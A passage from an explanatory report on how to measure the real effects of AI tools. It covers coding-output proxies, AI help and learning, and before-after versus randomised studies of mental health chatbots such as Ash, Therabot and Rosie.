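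Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further towards the people who use the software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. These are their estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own:

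| What they counted | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A company could report an increase of 30%, 180% or more than 1,600% from the same tools, depending on what it counted. Demirer and colleagues attribute these differences to bottlenecks at the stages people still do. Suppose a release takes 40 hours of coding and 60 hours of review, testing and coordination. If AI makes the coding three times as fast, the total falls from 100 hours to about 73, which allows about 36% more releases in the same time.

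Even released software has no benefit unless somebody uses it. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the researchers found a moderate overall increase in new apps but no increase in their total usage during the first three months. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or good ones may take longer to find users. The data also leave out most software that companies build for themselves, as well as small tools that people write for their own use, so they may miss some benefits. A 30% increase in releases would be a large gain if the additional ones were as good as the earlier ones.

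### Practice scores and skill

When the benefit is learning, the proxy and the outcome can move in opposite directions. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the assistant and gave everyone the same three test questions. Participants could skip any question, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

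With the assistant, people solved more of the practice problems. On the test, they did worse:

| Experiment | Recruited | Analysed | Solved (AI group) | Solved (control) | Skipped (AI group) | Skipped (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 354 | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 667 | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 201 | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

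The first experiment had a serious flaw. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, where people who couldn't do fractions could ask the AI for the answers. The remaining control group was therefore probably better at fractions than the AI group from the start.

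In the second experiment, the researchers instead used an unaided pretest to decide whom to exclude, and lost similar shares of both groups (12% and 13%). The gap in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but remained statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was no longer significant. When they kept only people who had answered all three pretest questions correctly, the AI group still did worse, at 78% compared with 85%. In the reading experiment, they removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group to make the groups equal in size, and the AI group still did worse, at 78% compared with 89%.

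The evidence that AI help lowered unaided scores is fairly good, but the evidence that it made people give up is more mixed. The experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately, so they don't show whether the effect lasts or builds up. The assistant also gave complete answers on request. In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. People chose how to use the assistant, so this gap may not mean that hints are safer. Those who said they hadn't used it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group, although both groups had practised without AI. That difference is probably due to the kind of people who ignored the assistant, and the higher scores of those who asked for hints could have a similar explanation.

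### Choosing a better outcome

Better outcomes usually take longer to measure, but many are not exotic:

| Assistant | Convenient measure | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health chatbot | Mood straight after a session | Depression score or sleep on a fixed date three months later |
| Companion app | Minutes of use | Loneliness and time spent with other people after several months |
| Coding tool | Merged pull requests | Features that customers use, and faults found later |
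| Tutor | Practice problems solved | Score on a new test weeks later, without the tutor |

Researchers should choose the main outcome before they see the results. If a product does nothing and a team tests 20 unrelated outcomes, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The outcome should also matter to the user, which depends on what the user wanted. Somebody who can't sleep at two in the morning may only want to feel calmer straight away, and a mood rating after the session is then a reasonable measure. The rating becomes a proxy when a developer uses it to claim that the app treats depression.

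Measurement should continue after the novelty has faded, because early enthusiasm can make a product look too good and early measurements can miss benefits that take time to develop. At the company that ordered a doubling, the estimated effect of AI on pull requests grew from 1.5-fold after three months of use to 2-fold after nine.

Researchers should test people without the assistant when their own skill matters. A student who will sit an exam alone, for example, needs to be able to solve the problems alone. An employer can sensibly measure a programmer and AI working together if the programmer will always have AI, since they don't need to write every line unaided. But the programmer may still have to spot the AI's mistakes, and the employer can only find out whether they can do so by having them review code without its help.

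## The Ash chatbot study as a worked case

Ash is a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. The main study of its effects is a before-after study that raises most of the problems described so far, and the paper gives enough detail to estimate how large some of them could be. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed about 300 adults in the United States who started using Ash in mid-2025. The researchers posted the first version of the paper in November 2025 and a much longer revision in September 2026.

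Thomas Hull, Lizhe Zhang and Caitlin Stamatis, who contributed to the revision, are current or former employees of Slingshot. Patricia Areán holds advisor shares in the company. Matteo Malgaroli has received a research grant from it, administered through New York University.

### From 1,808 records to 299 people

The participants had responded to adverts on Meta. To qualify, they had to score at least 10 on either the PHQ-9 or the GAD-7 and complete at least one follow-up survey. The team excluded people with psychosis, severe substance use problems or a high risk of suicide.

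| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| User records reviewed | | 1,808 |
| Potentially fraudulent | 563 | 1,245 |
| Declined to take part | 344 | 901 |
| Technical problems | 56 | 845 |
| Did not meet the inclusion criteria | 540 | 305 |

The revision covers 299 people instead of 305.

Some of these exclusions could have left a sample more likely to do well than Ash's ordinary users. For example, the team treated a blank or "idk" answer to the question about a participant's top goal as a sign of potential fraud. That may catch bots and careless respondents, but it would also catch a depressed person who had no idea what they wanted from a chatbot.

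The follow-up rule matters more. In the version with 305 people, Hull and colleagues describe their approach as "intent-to-treat", but the 305 exclude anyone who tried Ash, disliked it and ignored every later survey. Such people are presumably among the 540, and the paper's text doesn't separate them from people whose scores were too low. If there were 100 of them and none had improved, including them would reduce an average improvement of 5 points among the other 299 to 3.7. The actual number of such people could be much smaller or larger, so the size of this bias is unknown.

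### The fall in scores

These are the results in the revision:

| | Start | 6 weeks | 10 weeks | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 299 | 217 | 159 | 197 | 185 |
| Average PHQ-9 | 15.45 | 10.78 | 10.21 | 9.78 | 9.41 |
| d for depression | | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Average GAD-7 | 13.06 | 9.46 | 9.41 | 8.79 | 8.91 |
| d for anxiety | | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

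The 10-week effect sizes, 0.93 for depression and 0.79 for anxiety, are the same in both versions. By convention, the change in depression is large and the change in anxiety is just short of large. The average user went from moderately severe depression to the bottom of the moderate range.

Regression to the mean probably explains part of the fall. If people who respond to such adverts average 10 on the PHQ-9, and scores ten weeks apart correlate at 0.55, the formula from earlier gives a fall of about 2.5 of the 5.2 points. For regression to explain the whole fall, their average would have to be about 3.8, close to the general public's. That seems too low for people who click on an advert for mental health support, although a weaker correlation would allow a higher average. The entry rule also makes regression somewhat weaker, because people could qualify through anxiety without an unusually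 high depression score.

Most of the improvement came early. In the revision's statistical model, depression scores fell by about 2.8 points more in the first two weeks than in the next two, and by about 2.6 points more than in weeks five and six. Those figures imply that roughly 3.4 points of the 4.7-point drop by week 6 had occurred by week 2. Natural recovery at a steady pace would look more gradual. A quick drop followed by a plateau is consistent with both regression to the mean and a chatbot that brought fast relief.

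Expectations could have contributed, but the published data don't show by how much. Participants had chosen to try an AI for their mental health. They also answered the surveys as part of using Ash, which presented the surveys as a way to reflect and track progress. That gives people a reason to notice improvement and perhaps to overstate it.

Other treatment could also explain some of the improvement. In the revision, 37% of participants were taking psychiatric medication and 24% were in psychotherapy. Only 2 of the 17 people in the fastest-improving group were taking medication, compared with 74 of the 171 classed as non-responders, so people already taking it don't seem to account for the average improvement. The most important figure would be the number of people who started or changed a treatment around the time they downloaded Ash, but a yes-or-no question about treatment can't measure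 that. The effect of the season is also unknown, since the first ten weeks fell between mid-May and mid-September.

### The missing answers

At week 10, 140 of the 299 people did not supply scores. If those 140 had not improved at all, the average fall across all 299 would be about 2.8 points instead of 5.2. If they had improved by an average of 3 points, it would be about 4.2.

At least 38 of the 197 people who answered at six months had missed the week-10 survey, yet the average score was slightly lower than before. This counts against the idea that everyone who skipped week 10 was doing badly. But people who come back may be doing better than those who never do, and they also had several more months to recover.

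Hull and colleagues also tested what predicted not answering. They included each person's last recorded depression score (PHQ-9) as well as the baseline one, which is better than the baseline-only checks in the previous examples. Each extra point on the last score was associated with 7% higher odds of not answering. This was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from 3% lower to 18% higher, so the data are compatible with no bias or quite a lot of it. For someone whose last score was 5 points worse, the interval runs from 13% lower odds of not answering to 2.3 times the odds.

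The earlier version of the analysis assumed that scores were missing at random. In the revision, the researchers used a model in which dropout could depend on how people were doing, because people might have left when they did not improve. They chose this model even though the missing-at-random model scored better on a standard measure of fit.

Both analyses sorted people into three groups by the path of their depression, anxiety, social support and activity:

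| | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid improving | 9.5% | 5.7% |
| Improving | 42.3% | 37.1% |
| Non-responders | 48.2% | 57.2% |

In the original version, a small majority of participants improved, but in the revision a clear majority were non-responders. The new assumption about dropout may explain the change, but the revision also added data from six and twelve months and removed six people, which could have contributed.

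The last column does not show that Ash helped 43% of its users. Some users of an inert app would also improve, and others would not. Someone in the improving group might have improved without Ash, and Ash may have kept a "non-responder" from getting worse.

### Use and improvement

In the abstract of the pilot version with 305 people, Hull and colleagues reported that engagement was associated with improving outcomes. The revision splits people into groups, and the association differs between them. Among rapid improvers, each additional standard deviation of use in a two-week period was associated with a fall in depression about 2.0 points larger. Among ordinary improvers, the fall was about 0.5 points larger. Among non-responders, heavier use was associated with a worse change, by about 0.8 points.

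Weighting those three figures by group size gives an overall slope of about 0.2 points in the wrong direction, which is close to zero. The team also used people's depression scores to form the groups, then tested what predicted changes in the same scores within each group. These results aren't good evidence of a dose effect. They don't suggest that heavy use is harmful either, because people may use Ash more when they feel worse.

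The same goes for the finding that people who felt a stronger bond with Ash at week 2 improved more. Most of the average improvement had already happened by then, and people who feel better may well feel warmer toward the chatbot.

### Comparing Ash with other people's control groups

Hull and colleagues acknowledge that, without a control group, the improvement may reflect spontaneous remission or placebo effects. But they argue that the result is consistent with the randomised trial of Therabot and exceeds three benchmarks: a 16% improvement among control groups in therapy trials, a placebo effect of g = 0.28 for digital treatments, and a 12.5% rate of spontaneous remission from depression. They also note that a smaller share of users got worse than the 12% reported for waitlists.

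This method uses control groups from other studies to estimate how a product's users would have fared without it. It works well when untreated people have much the same outcome everywhere, as with a disease that is almost always fatal. Untreated depression varies much more. In Tong and colleagues' meta-analysis, control groups improved by between 0.12 and 0.57 within eight weeks, depending on how severe their symptoms were at the start. A benchmark therefore has to come from people who resemble the product's users and were assessed over a similar period on the same measure.

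The 16% and the 12.5% can't be compared with an average fall in scores because both are shares of people. The 16% comes from a 2021 meta-analysis of psychotherapy trials and is the share of people on waitlists whose symptoms at least halved. The 12.5% is the share of waitlisted people who no longer had depression after a median of eight weeks.

The figure to compare with the 16% waitlist benchmark would be the share of Ash users whose depression scores halved. If scores were roughly normally distributed, the published averages imply that about a third of those who answered at week 10 had halved theirs, which would be double the benchmark. But if none of those who didn't answer had, the share among all 299 users would be about 17%, almost the same as on a waitlist. The study has no close equivalent for remission because it did not include clinical diagnoses.

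The placebo figure of 0.28 is a better match because it is also a before-after change, measured in people using sham apps. But it is for anxiety, so it should be compared with Ash's 0.79 for anxiety, not its 0.93 for depression. The same researchers later estimated that depression improved by 0.44 with a sham, or by 0.69 in trials of people with psychiatric disorders. Ash's 0.93 is higher than both, but by a smaller margin.

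The comparison with Therabot mixes two kinds of measure. The main result of a randomised trial is the difference between groups, whereas a before-after study measures all change, including any that would have happened without the product. Ash could therefore match Therabot's result in a before-after study and still be much less useful.

Even if the benchmarks were perfect, exceeding each one separately would not show that the app works. Suppose an app does nothing, but regression to the mean, natural recovery and expectations each lower symptom scores by 0.3 standard deviations. Its users would improve by 0.9 standard deviations, three times what any one of those causes can explain. Adding up the published benchmarks would also be wrong, because the improvement with sham apps already includes regression and natural recovery.

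That makes the sham groups the most useful comparison available. Subtracting 0.69 or 0.44 from Ash's 0.93 leaves 0.24 or 0.49, a small to medium benefit. If the people missing at week 10 had improved by 3 points instead of 5.2, Ash's figure would drop to about 0.74 and the remainder would be between 0.05 and 0.30. These calculations are very rough because the sham trials recruited different people and also had dropouts, so the true benefit could be above or below these estimates.

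The 12-month results make the choice of benchmark look even more important. At ten weeks, Ash users were well ahead of Tong and colleagues' control groups, even the severely depressed groups, which had improved by 0.57. By about a year, Ash users had improved by 0.98 and control groups that could continue their usual care had improved by 0.95, though publication bias may have inflated the control figure. Ash may have helped people recover sooner than they otherwise would have, which would be a real benefit. Or the early lead may have arisen because the study recruited people at a low point and lost half of them by week 10.

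Dropout is less of a problem when comparing how many people got worse. By week 6, only 5 of the 218 people assessed in the earlier analysis had got worse on the PHQ-9. For the rate to reach 12% of all 305, about 32 of the 87 missing people, more than a third, would have had to get worse. But people who join in a crisis are less likely to get worse than people who join at their usual level, and a different definition of getting worse would also change the rate.

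A team that has to rely on outside benchmarks could make them more convincing by choosing them before seeing its own results. It could also obtain individual records from earlier control groups, keep only people with similar starting scores and treatment, and apply its own follow-up rule by dropping anyone who never answered a second survey. Even then, the benchmarks would not match a study that recruits people at the moment they decide to click on an advert.

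### The reception and the change of title

Aguilar (2025), in *Therapy chatbot study lands with a thud*, a newsletter from the health news outlet STAT, reported that experts considered the work an important step in studying mental health chatbots, but one with numerous limitations, and thought the safety tests less comprehensive than Slingshot implied. Aguilar concluded that the study "doesn't prove anything". That is fair regarding whether Ash caused the improvement, but the study did show that a few hundred people would use such a chatbot for weeks, and they spent an average of nine hours with it.

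A consultant to Slingshot, who disclosed the connection, reached a similar view on causation in The Hemingway Report's *Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study*. The consultant cited the missing control group, the other treatments and the 47% of participants with incomplete assessments as reasons for caution, and also noted that people with lower incomes were less likely to improve. That finding looks less certain in the revision. Higher income was still associated with being an ordinary improver, but 10 of the 17 rapid improvers had household incomes below $25,000. With a group that small, either pattern could be due to chance.

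The claim in the title also changed. In November 2025, Hull and colleagues wrote that the AI "Reduces Depression and Anxiety". They later retitled the paper as a "real-world pilot", described its aim in the abstract as evaluating feasibility, and said that users "reported reductions" in their scores. The new wording is much closer to what a before-after study can support. The study design and the effect sizes at ten weeks were the same in both versions.

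Later papers don't always keep the more careful wording of earlier ones. In a later paper on Ash users with chronic illnesses, Slingshot researchers and a colleague cite the pilot, the Therabot trial and a study of another chatbot as showing "preliminary efficacy" for depression and anxiety. Efficacy normally means an effect caused by the treatment, but the Ash pilot, unlike the Therabot trial, had no control group.

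### Later studies of Ash

The first of two follow-up studies in 2026 dropped the requirement for high symptom scores. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, analysed 1,284 new users who answered short questionnaires at the start and at week 4. Life satisfaction, relationship satisfaction, sleep quality and the number of days people left home all improved, with effect sizes (d) between 0.14 and 0.26. Sleep quality, for instance, rose from 4.4 to 5.0 on a scale from 0 to 10.

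These changes are far smaller than those in the pilot. We would expect this if the pilot's cut-off had produced much of its effect, but the studies also differ in other ways. The newer study measured daily functioning with single questions, which are noisier, and functioning may change more slowly than symptoms. People could also complete the baseline up to a week after first talking to Ash, so the study may have missed some early improvement.

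Everyone in the analysis had stayed long enough to answer at week 4. The researchers compared them with a random sample of 1,000 users who were still active in their fourth week. Participants had used Ash on 17.7 days out of 28, compared with 12.4 in the random sample, and had sent about twice as many messages (a median of 510 against 264). The random sample also left out people who had quit by week 4, so the gap between participants and all new users must be even wider.

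Van Swearingen and colleagues name regression to the mean and natural recovery as possible explanations and say they can't attribute the changes to Ash. They also use an outside benchmark again, describing the improvement in sleep as comparable to that of patients receiving medication, after allowing for the length of treatment. Those patients also regress to the mean and expect to sleep better, so a similar improvement doesn't imply that Ash works as well as the medication.

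The second follow-up has a non-randomised comparison group. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people with chronic health conditions who had registered for Ash six months earlier. It compared 169 active users, who had used Ash at least six times, with 73 non-users, who had used it once or never. Among active users, 61% said their mental health had improved over the six months, compared with 34% of non-users. Active users also had lower depression scores, and a smaller share of them missed work at least monthly because of their mental health (24% against 45%).

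A third of non-users reported improvement, which shows how often people improve without the product. The gap between the groups is harder to interpret, because motivation or early improvement may have led active users to keep using the app. Active users were also more likely to take their medication reliably (92% versus 76%). The researchers suggest that better mental health could explain this, but conscientious people may be better at keeping up with both medication and apps. They list this "healthy adherer" effect as a limitation.

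Only 4.5% of the active users invited completed the survey, as did 0.7% of the non-users, who were also offered a $10 gift card in reminder emails. Someone who barely used an app but answers its survey half a year later is unlikely to be a typical non-user. The team still used the difference in absences to estimate that a company with 1,000 employees would save about $1 million a year, which assumes that Ash caused the whole difference. It advised readers to treat its cost estimates as a plausible range.

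Two other papers from 2026 draw on larger pools of users. *Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users* (Wolfe, Su and colleagues, 2026) examines how patterns of use are associated with clinical outcomes. Van Swearingen and colleagues report that both intensive users and people who used Ash in shorter bursts improved. A sample of 100,000 makes such averages precise, but it doesn't show how these users would have fared without Ash.

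Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier*, asked users how helpful they found Ash and what kept them from seeing a human therapist. Of the 1,261 people who completed the survey, they analysed the 395 who had written answers in their own words. The survey can show why people choose a chatbot, but not how much better off they are for using it. Some users may have no realistic alternative, which matters for deciding what to compare Ash with.

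No controlled trial of Ash appears to have been published by early December 2026, though one may be under way. The September 2026 survey cites randomised trials of other chatbots but none of Ash, and it calls for prospective studies linked to insurance claims. The four-week study calls for controlled studies.

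## Trials with control groups set against before-after results

Nobody knows how Ash's users would have fared without it, but randomised trials of other chatbots show how much their comparison groups improved. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, on 210 adults recruited through adverts on Meta. The participants had symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to Therabot for four weeks, with daily prompts to use it, and the other 104 to a waitlist.

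The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that PHQ-9 depression scores fell by 6.13 points in four weeks with Therabot and by 2.63 points on the waitlist. A before-after study of the Therabot users would have reported the full 6.13 points. The waitlist group improved 43% as much without the chatbot, so the difference between the groups was 3.5 points.

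Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Even if the averages cover only the 142 participants with depression, the confidence interval would run from about 1.5 to 5.5 points. Only seven people withdrew in eight weeks, so dropout has little effect on the result.

The waitlist also changes how many people seem to have been helped. If the changes were roughly normally distributed, about 57% of Therabot users had a clinically meaningful improvement of at least 5 points within four weeks, but so did about 35% of people on the waitlist. Therabot's contribution would be the 22 percentage points in between, which is still a large benefit. (The average difference of 3.5 points is below 5, but the threshold is for change in one person, and a difference between groups doesn't have to reach it to matter.)

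By eight weeks, scores had fallen by 7.93 points with Therabot and 4.22 on the waitlist. The prompts had stopped after week four, though people could keep using the chatbot. After the prompts stopped, Therabot users improved by another 1.8 points and the waitlist group by another 1.6, so the benefit barely changed. A before-after study would have measured only the users' improvement and might have concluded that the benefit kept growing.

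Even a randomised trial can be reported to the public as a before-after result. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) describes an average 51% reduction in depressive symptoms among Therabot users. If the 51% refers to the fall of 7.93 points, users started at about 15.5, and a waitlist group that started at the same level would have improved by 27%.

For anxiety, the difference between groups was d = 0.84 at four weeks and 0.79 at eight. The change in anxiety among Ash users at ten weeks was also 0.79, but that was a before-after figure.

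### Whether a waitlist exaggerates the benefit

Critics of waitlists argue that waiting can leave people worse off than if they had never joined a trial. Somebody who expects to get a chatbot in eight weeks may put off seeing a doctor or be disappointed. Part of the difference between the groups would then come from harm to the control group.

In psychotherapy trials, waitlist groups improved less than usual-care groups, but usual care includes some treatment, so the gap could mean that the care helps, that waiting does harm, or both. A clearer test of whether waiting does harm would compare people who expect a treatment later with similar people who fill in the same questionnaires but expect no treatment.

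Therabot's waitlist group doesn't seem to have done unusually badly. It improved by about 0.44 standard deviations of the individual changes, compared with 0.23 for the waitlist groups that Tong and colleagues pooled, although they used a somewhat different formula. If being asked to wait reduced people's improvement by 1 point, Therabot's benefit would be 2.5 points instead of 3.5. Waiting could explain the whole difference only if people would have improved by 6.13 points in four weeks without being asked to wait, more than twice as much as they did.

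Expectations are probably a larger problem, because everyone knew who had the chatbot. The comparison of sham apps with waitlists suggested that having an app and believing in it improves outcomes by roughly 0.2 standard deviations. Therabot's advantage in depression was about 0.58 on a similar scale, so an expectancy effect of 0.2 would account for about a third of it. But a chatbot that answers in fluent sentences could raise expectations more than a sham app does.

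A waitlist can also be a realistic comparison. The Mental Elf mentions a report that waits for psychological therapies at one English mental health trust exceed a year. For people in that queue, the alternative to a chatbot is waiting. But they are waiting for a therapist, and may be trying other things in the meantime.

### A therapy chatbot, ChatGPT and no chatbot

A trial with three groups can show whether a chatbot is better than nothing and whether its special features add anything. Kuta and colleagues assigned 44 people to a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, 60 to ChatGPT and 43 to no chatbot. They told both chatbot groups to hold three sessions a week for three weeks, and told the ChatGPT group to talk about whatever was bothering them, as if ChatGPT were an AI therapist.

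Both chatbots beat no chatbot on the PHQ-9, which is a favourable result for ChatGPT in particular, since nobody had adapted it for therapy. The other outcomes were less clear:

| Advantage over no chatbot (d) | ChatMind | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Depression severity and impairment | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Anxiety | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Well-being | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Only the PHQ-9 differences were statistically significant. All eight estimates favour the chatbots, but they are not independent, because the questionnaires overlap and the comparisons share a control group. The non-significant results are weak evidence against a benefit, because the team had calculated its minimum sample size for a very large effect (d = 1.24). An anxiety benefit of 0.37 would be well worth having if a larger trial confirmed it.

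The two chatbots differed by only 0.19 points on the PHQ-9. The groups were so small that the trial could easily have missed a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. ChatMind users were also less likely to complete all their sessions, so ChatMind could have been more effective per session and still produced similar overall results.

If the trial had compared only the two chatbots, a tie could have meant that both helped or that neither did. The third group makes it more likely that both helped. But the researchers asked its members not to use any chatbot for psychological help during the trial, so they may not have acted as they otherwise would have. Everyone got access to ChatMind afterwards, so this group was in effect on a waitlist too.

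### Rosie and the book club

Rosie is a chatbot that answers health questions from people who are pregnant or have a young baby. *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* (Norell, Marin Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 30 women to a Spanish version of Rosie or to a book club that sent them a children's board book each month. The researchers had three-month mental health results for 15 Rosie users and 13 book club members.

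The table shows the average falls in symptom scores in this pilot and in the Therabot trial:

| Trial and outcome | With chatbot | Comparison group | Difference | Comparison group's fall as a share of the chatbot group's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot, PHQ-9, 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 | 43% |
| Therabot, PHQ-9, 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 | 53% |
| Rosie pilot, GAD-7, 3 months | 2.00 | 1.46 | 0.54 | 73% |
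| Rosie pilot, perceived stress, 3 months | 12.20 | 4.62 | 7.58 | 38% |
| Rosie pilot, PHQ-9, 3 months | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 22% |

Anxiety fell significantly among Rosie users (p = 0.02) but not in the book club (p = 0.11). However, the two falls differed by only about half a point, and that difference was far from significant (p = 0.65), so the results don't show that Rosie reduced anxiety more than the book club did. Because similar changes can have p-values on either side of 0.05, researchers need to test the difference between the groups directly. Norell and colleagues did so, and they advise caution about the changes within the Rosie group.

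The result for stress looks more promising, because Rosie users improved 7.6 points more than the book club. But stress scores varied so much that the confidence interval runs from about 18 points in Rosie's favour to 3 points in the book club's.

One Rosie user's depression score rose from 4 to 12. Without her, the average score among Rosie users would have fallen by 1.29 points instead of 0.67. A before-after study of this size would therefore have shown nearly twice the benefit if she had skipped the last survey.

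Gallagher (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*, reports on a full trial of Rosie in English, published in *JAMA Network Open*. The trial enrolled 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old, and again used a book club for comparison. After 12 months, depression scores were 0.23 points lower with Rosie (confidence interval from 1.05 lower to 0.59 higher) and anxiety scores were 0.10 points higher (from 0.77 lower to 0.96 higher). Emergency visits, postnatal check-ups, use of effective contraception and sleep also did not differ significantly between the groups.

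This is good evidence that Rosie did not improve the average participant's depression score by much more than a point compared with the book club. It is weak evidence about people with depression, because the median PHQ-9 score at the start was 3. Half the participants scored 3 or less, so they could not have improved by 5 points. Rosie was also an information service whose designers hoped that reliable answers would reduce worry, whereas Therabot's designers were trying to treat people who were already unwell.

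The researchers suggest that the books and optional contact with staff may have helped the book club too, which would shrink the difference between the two groups. They can't check this without an untreated group. Still, a monthly children's book would have to be surprisingly effective to hide a large benefit from Rosie.

Among participants who were pregnant when they joined, Rosie users reported 1.4 times as many pregnancy complications as the book club group (confidence interval 1.02 to 1.92). This could be a harm, or Rosie may have taught people to recognise complications that the book club group didn't report. It could also be chance, since the trial tested many outcomes and the difference did not appear in the analyses that used all the surveys.

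### Advice, hobbies and personal conversation

Some trials give everyone a chatbot and vary the topic of conversation. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes one run at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with a representative sample of 2,302 people. Most of them spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. The control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants answered a follow-up survey two to three weeks later.

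In the advice group, 76% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 60% of the hobby group, since GPT-4o also makes suggestions about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, the advice group scored slightly lower than the hobby group on a combined measure of mood, symptoms and well-being (by 0.09, confidence interval 0.03 to 0.15). By the follow-up, the groups no longer clearly differed (the advice group was 0.02 lower, confidence interval 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher).

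People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, by 0.11 on the same scale. The hobby group showed the same pattern, with a gap of 0.17. Motivation could explain both gaps, as it could for heavier users of an app. A developer with no control group could have presented the 0.11 gap as evidence that the advice worked.

Without the control group, readers could also easily have blamed the advice for harm. In every condition, including the hobby group, roughly 6% to 8% of people crossed the threshold for likely depression or anxiety by the follow-up, or got reliably worse.

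The paper's full title says that AI advice "does not improve their well-being". The comparison with the hobby group alone can't establish this, because both kinds of conversation might have helped. However, well-being in both groups had returned roughly to where it started. The researchers had not selected participants for distress, so regression to the mean should be small and the before-after comparison is more informative than usual. It suggests little lasting benefit from either conversation, though a lasting benefit would be a lot to expect from 20 minutes.

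A four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI has a similar problem. They randomly assigned people to text or voice chatbots and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, and reported that participants were less lonely on average at the end. But every group had a chatbot, so the drop in loneliness is a before-after result. Random assignment can show whether voice reduced loneliness more than text did, but not whether having a chatbot reduced it at all.

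The choice of comparison also makes the trial's findings on personal conversation less clear. The researchers compared the other kinds of conversation with the open-ended one, in which people could talk about anything, including personal matters. If half of the open-ended conversations were personal, comparing the personal group with the open-ended group would show only about half of the effect of talking about personal matters. The non-personal group would be a better comparison for measuring that effect, while a waitlist would suit a test of whether people are better off having the chatbot.

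The same researchers also warned that longer daily use could reinforce problems such as socialising less. They did not assign people to use the chatbot for longer, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more. In the Rosie trial, heavier users had anxiety scores 1.63 points higher than lighter users, possibly because anxious parents ask more questions, but they also slept half an hour longer.

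### Comparisons with human company and group therapy

In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) studied 296 students in their first semester at university. For two weeks, each student interacted with a chatbot called Sam, interacted with a randomly chosen first-year student, or wrote a brief journal entry. Li had designed Sam to be consistently supportive, using principles from research on relationships, but students who talked to Sam benefited less than those who talked to another student.

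A before-after study would be especially unreliable here. Students who have just started university may become less lonely as they make friends, or lonelier once the welcome events end, and either change could be large enough to hide the chatbot's effect.

In the 15-minute experiment described earlier, GPT-3 relieved loneliness about as much as an anonymous stranger did. This is compatible with Li's result, because a fellow student you text every day for two weeks may become a friend. A university could act on Li's result by pairing up its first-years, which might help both students in each pair. For somebody who has nobody to text, the comparison with journaling is closer to the real choice.

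In a trial that *JAMA Network Open* published in April 2026, Anat Schoshani and colleagues compared a conversational AI platform with face-to-face group therapy for university students with psychological distress. Students who used the AI had lower anxiety scores after 12 weeks than students in group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026).

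Group therapy is a harder comparison for the AI than a waitlist. Students in both groups were getting help, so an expectancy effect should favour the AI less. If group therapy also works better than no help, the AI's benefit over no help would be larger than the difference the trial found.

The result could also reflect weaknesses in the group therapy. A student who skips sessions or dislikes talking in front of others will get little from it, whereas an AI is available in private at any hour. This advantage matters to a university choosing between the two services as they are, but it doesn't show that the AI would outperform well-attended group therapy or an individual therapist.

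Students who felt a stronger bond with the AI used it more, and the researchers linked this indirectly to greater improvement. As with Ash, the bond could be a result of improvement as well as a cause. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports the researchers' view that the AI is probably best suited to be "an adjunct or early intervention tool".

### What the reviews find

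*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials from the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. Depression improved by g = 0.21 more with generative AI than in the comparison groups, which is about 1.3 points on the PHQ-9 if scores have a standard deviation of 6. Anxiety improved by g = 0.14 more, but this difference was not statistically significant.

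Other reviews, which include different sets of trials and older kinds of chatbot, have found larger average benefits for depression. In this table, positive numbers favour the chatbot, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals:

| Trials pooled | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
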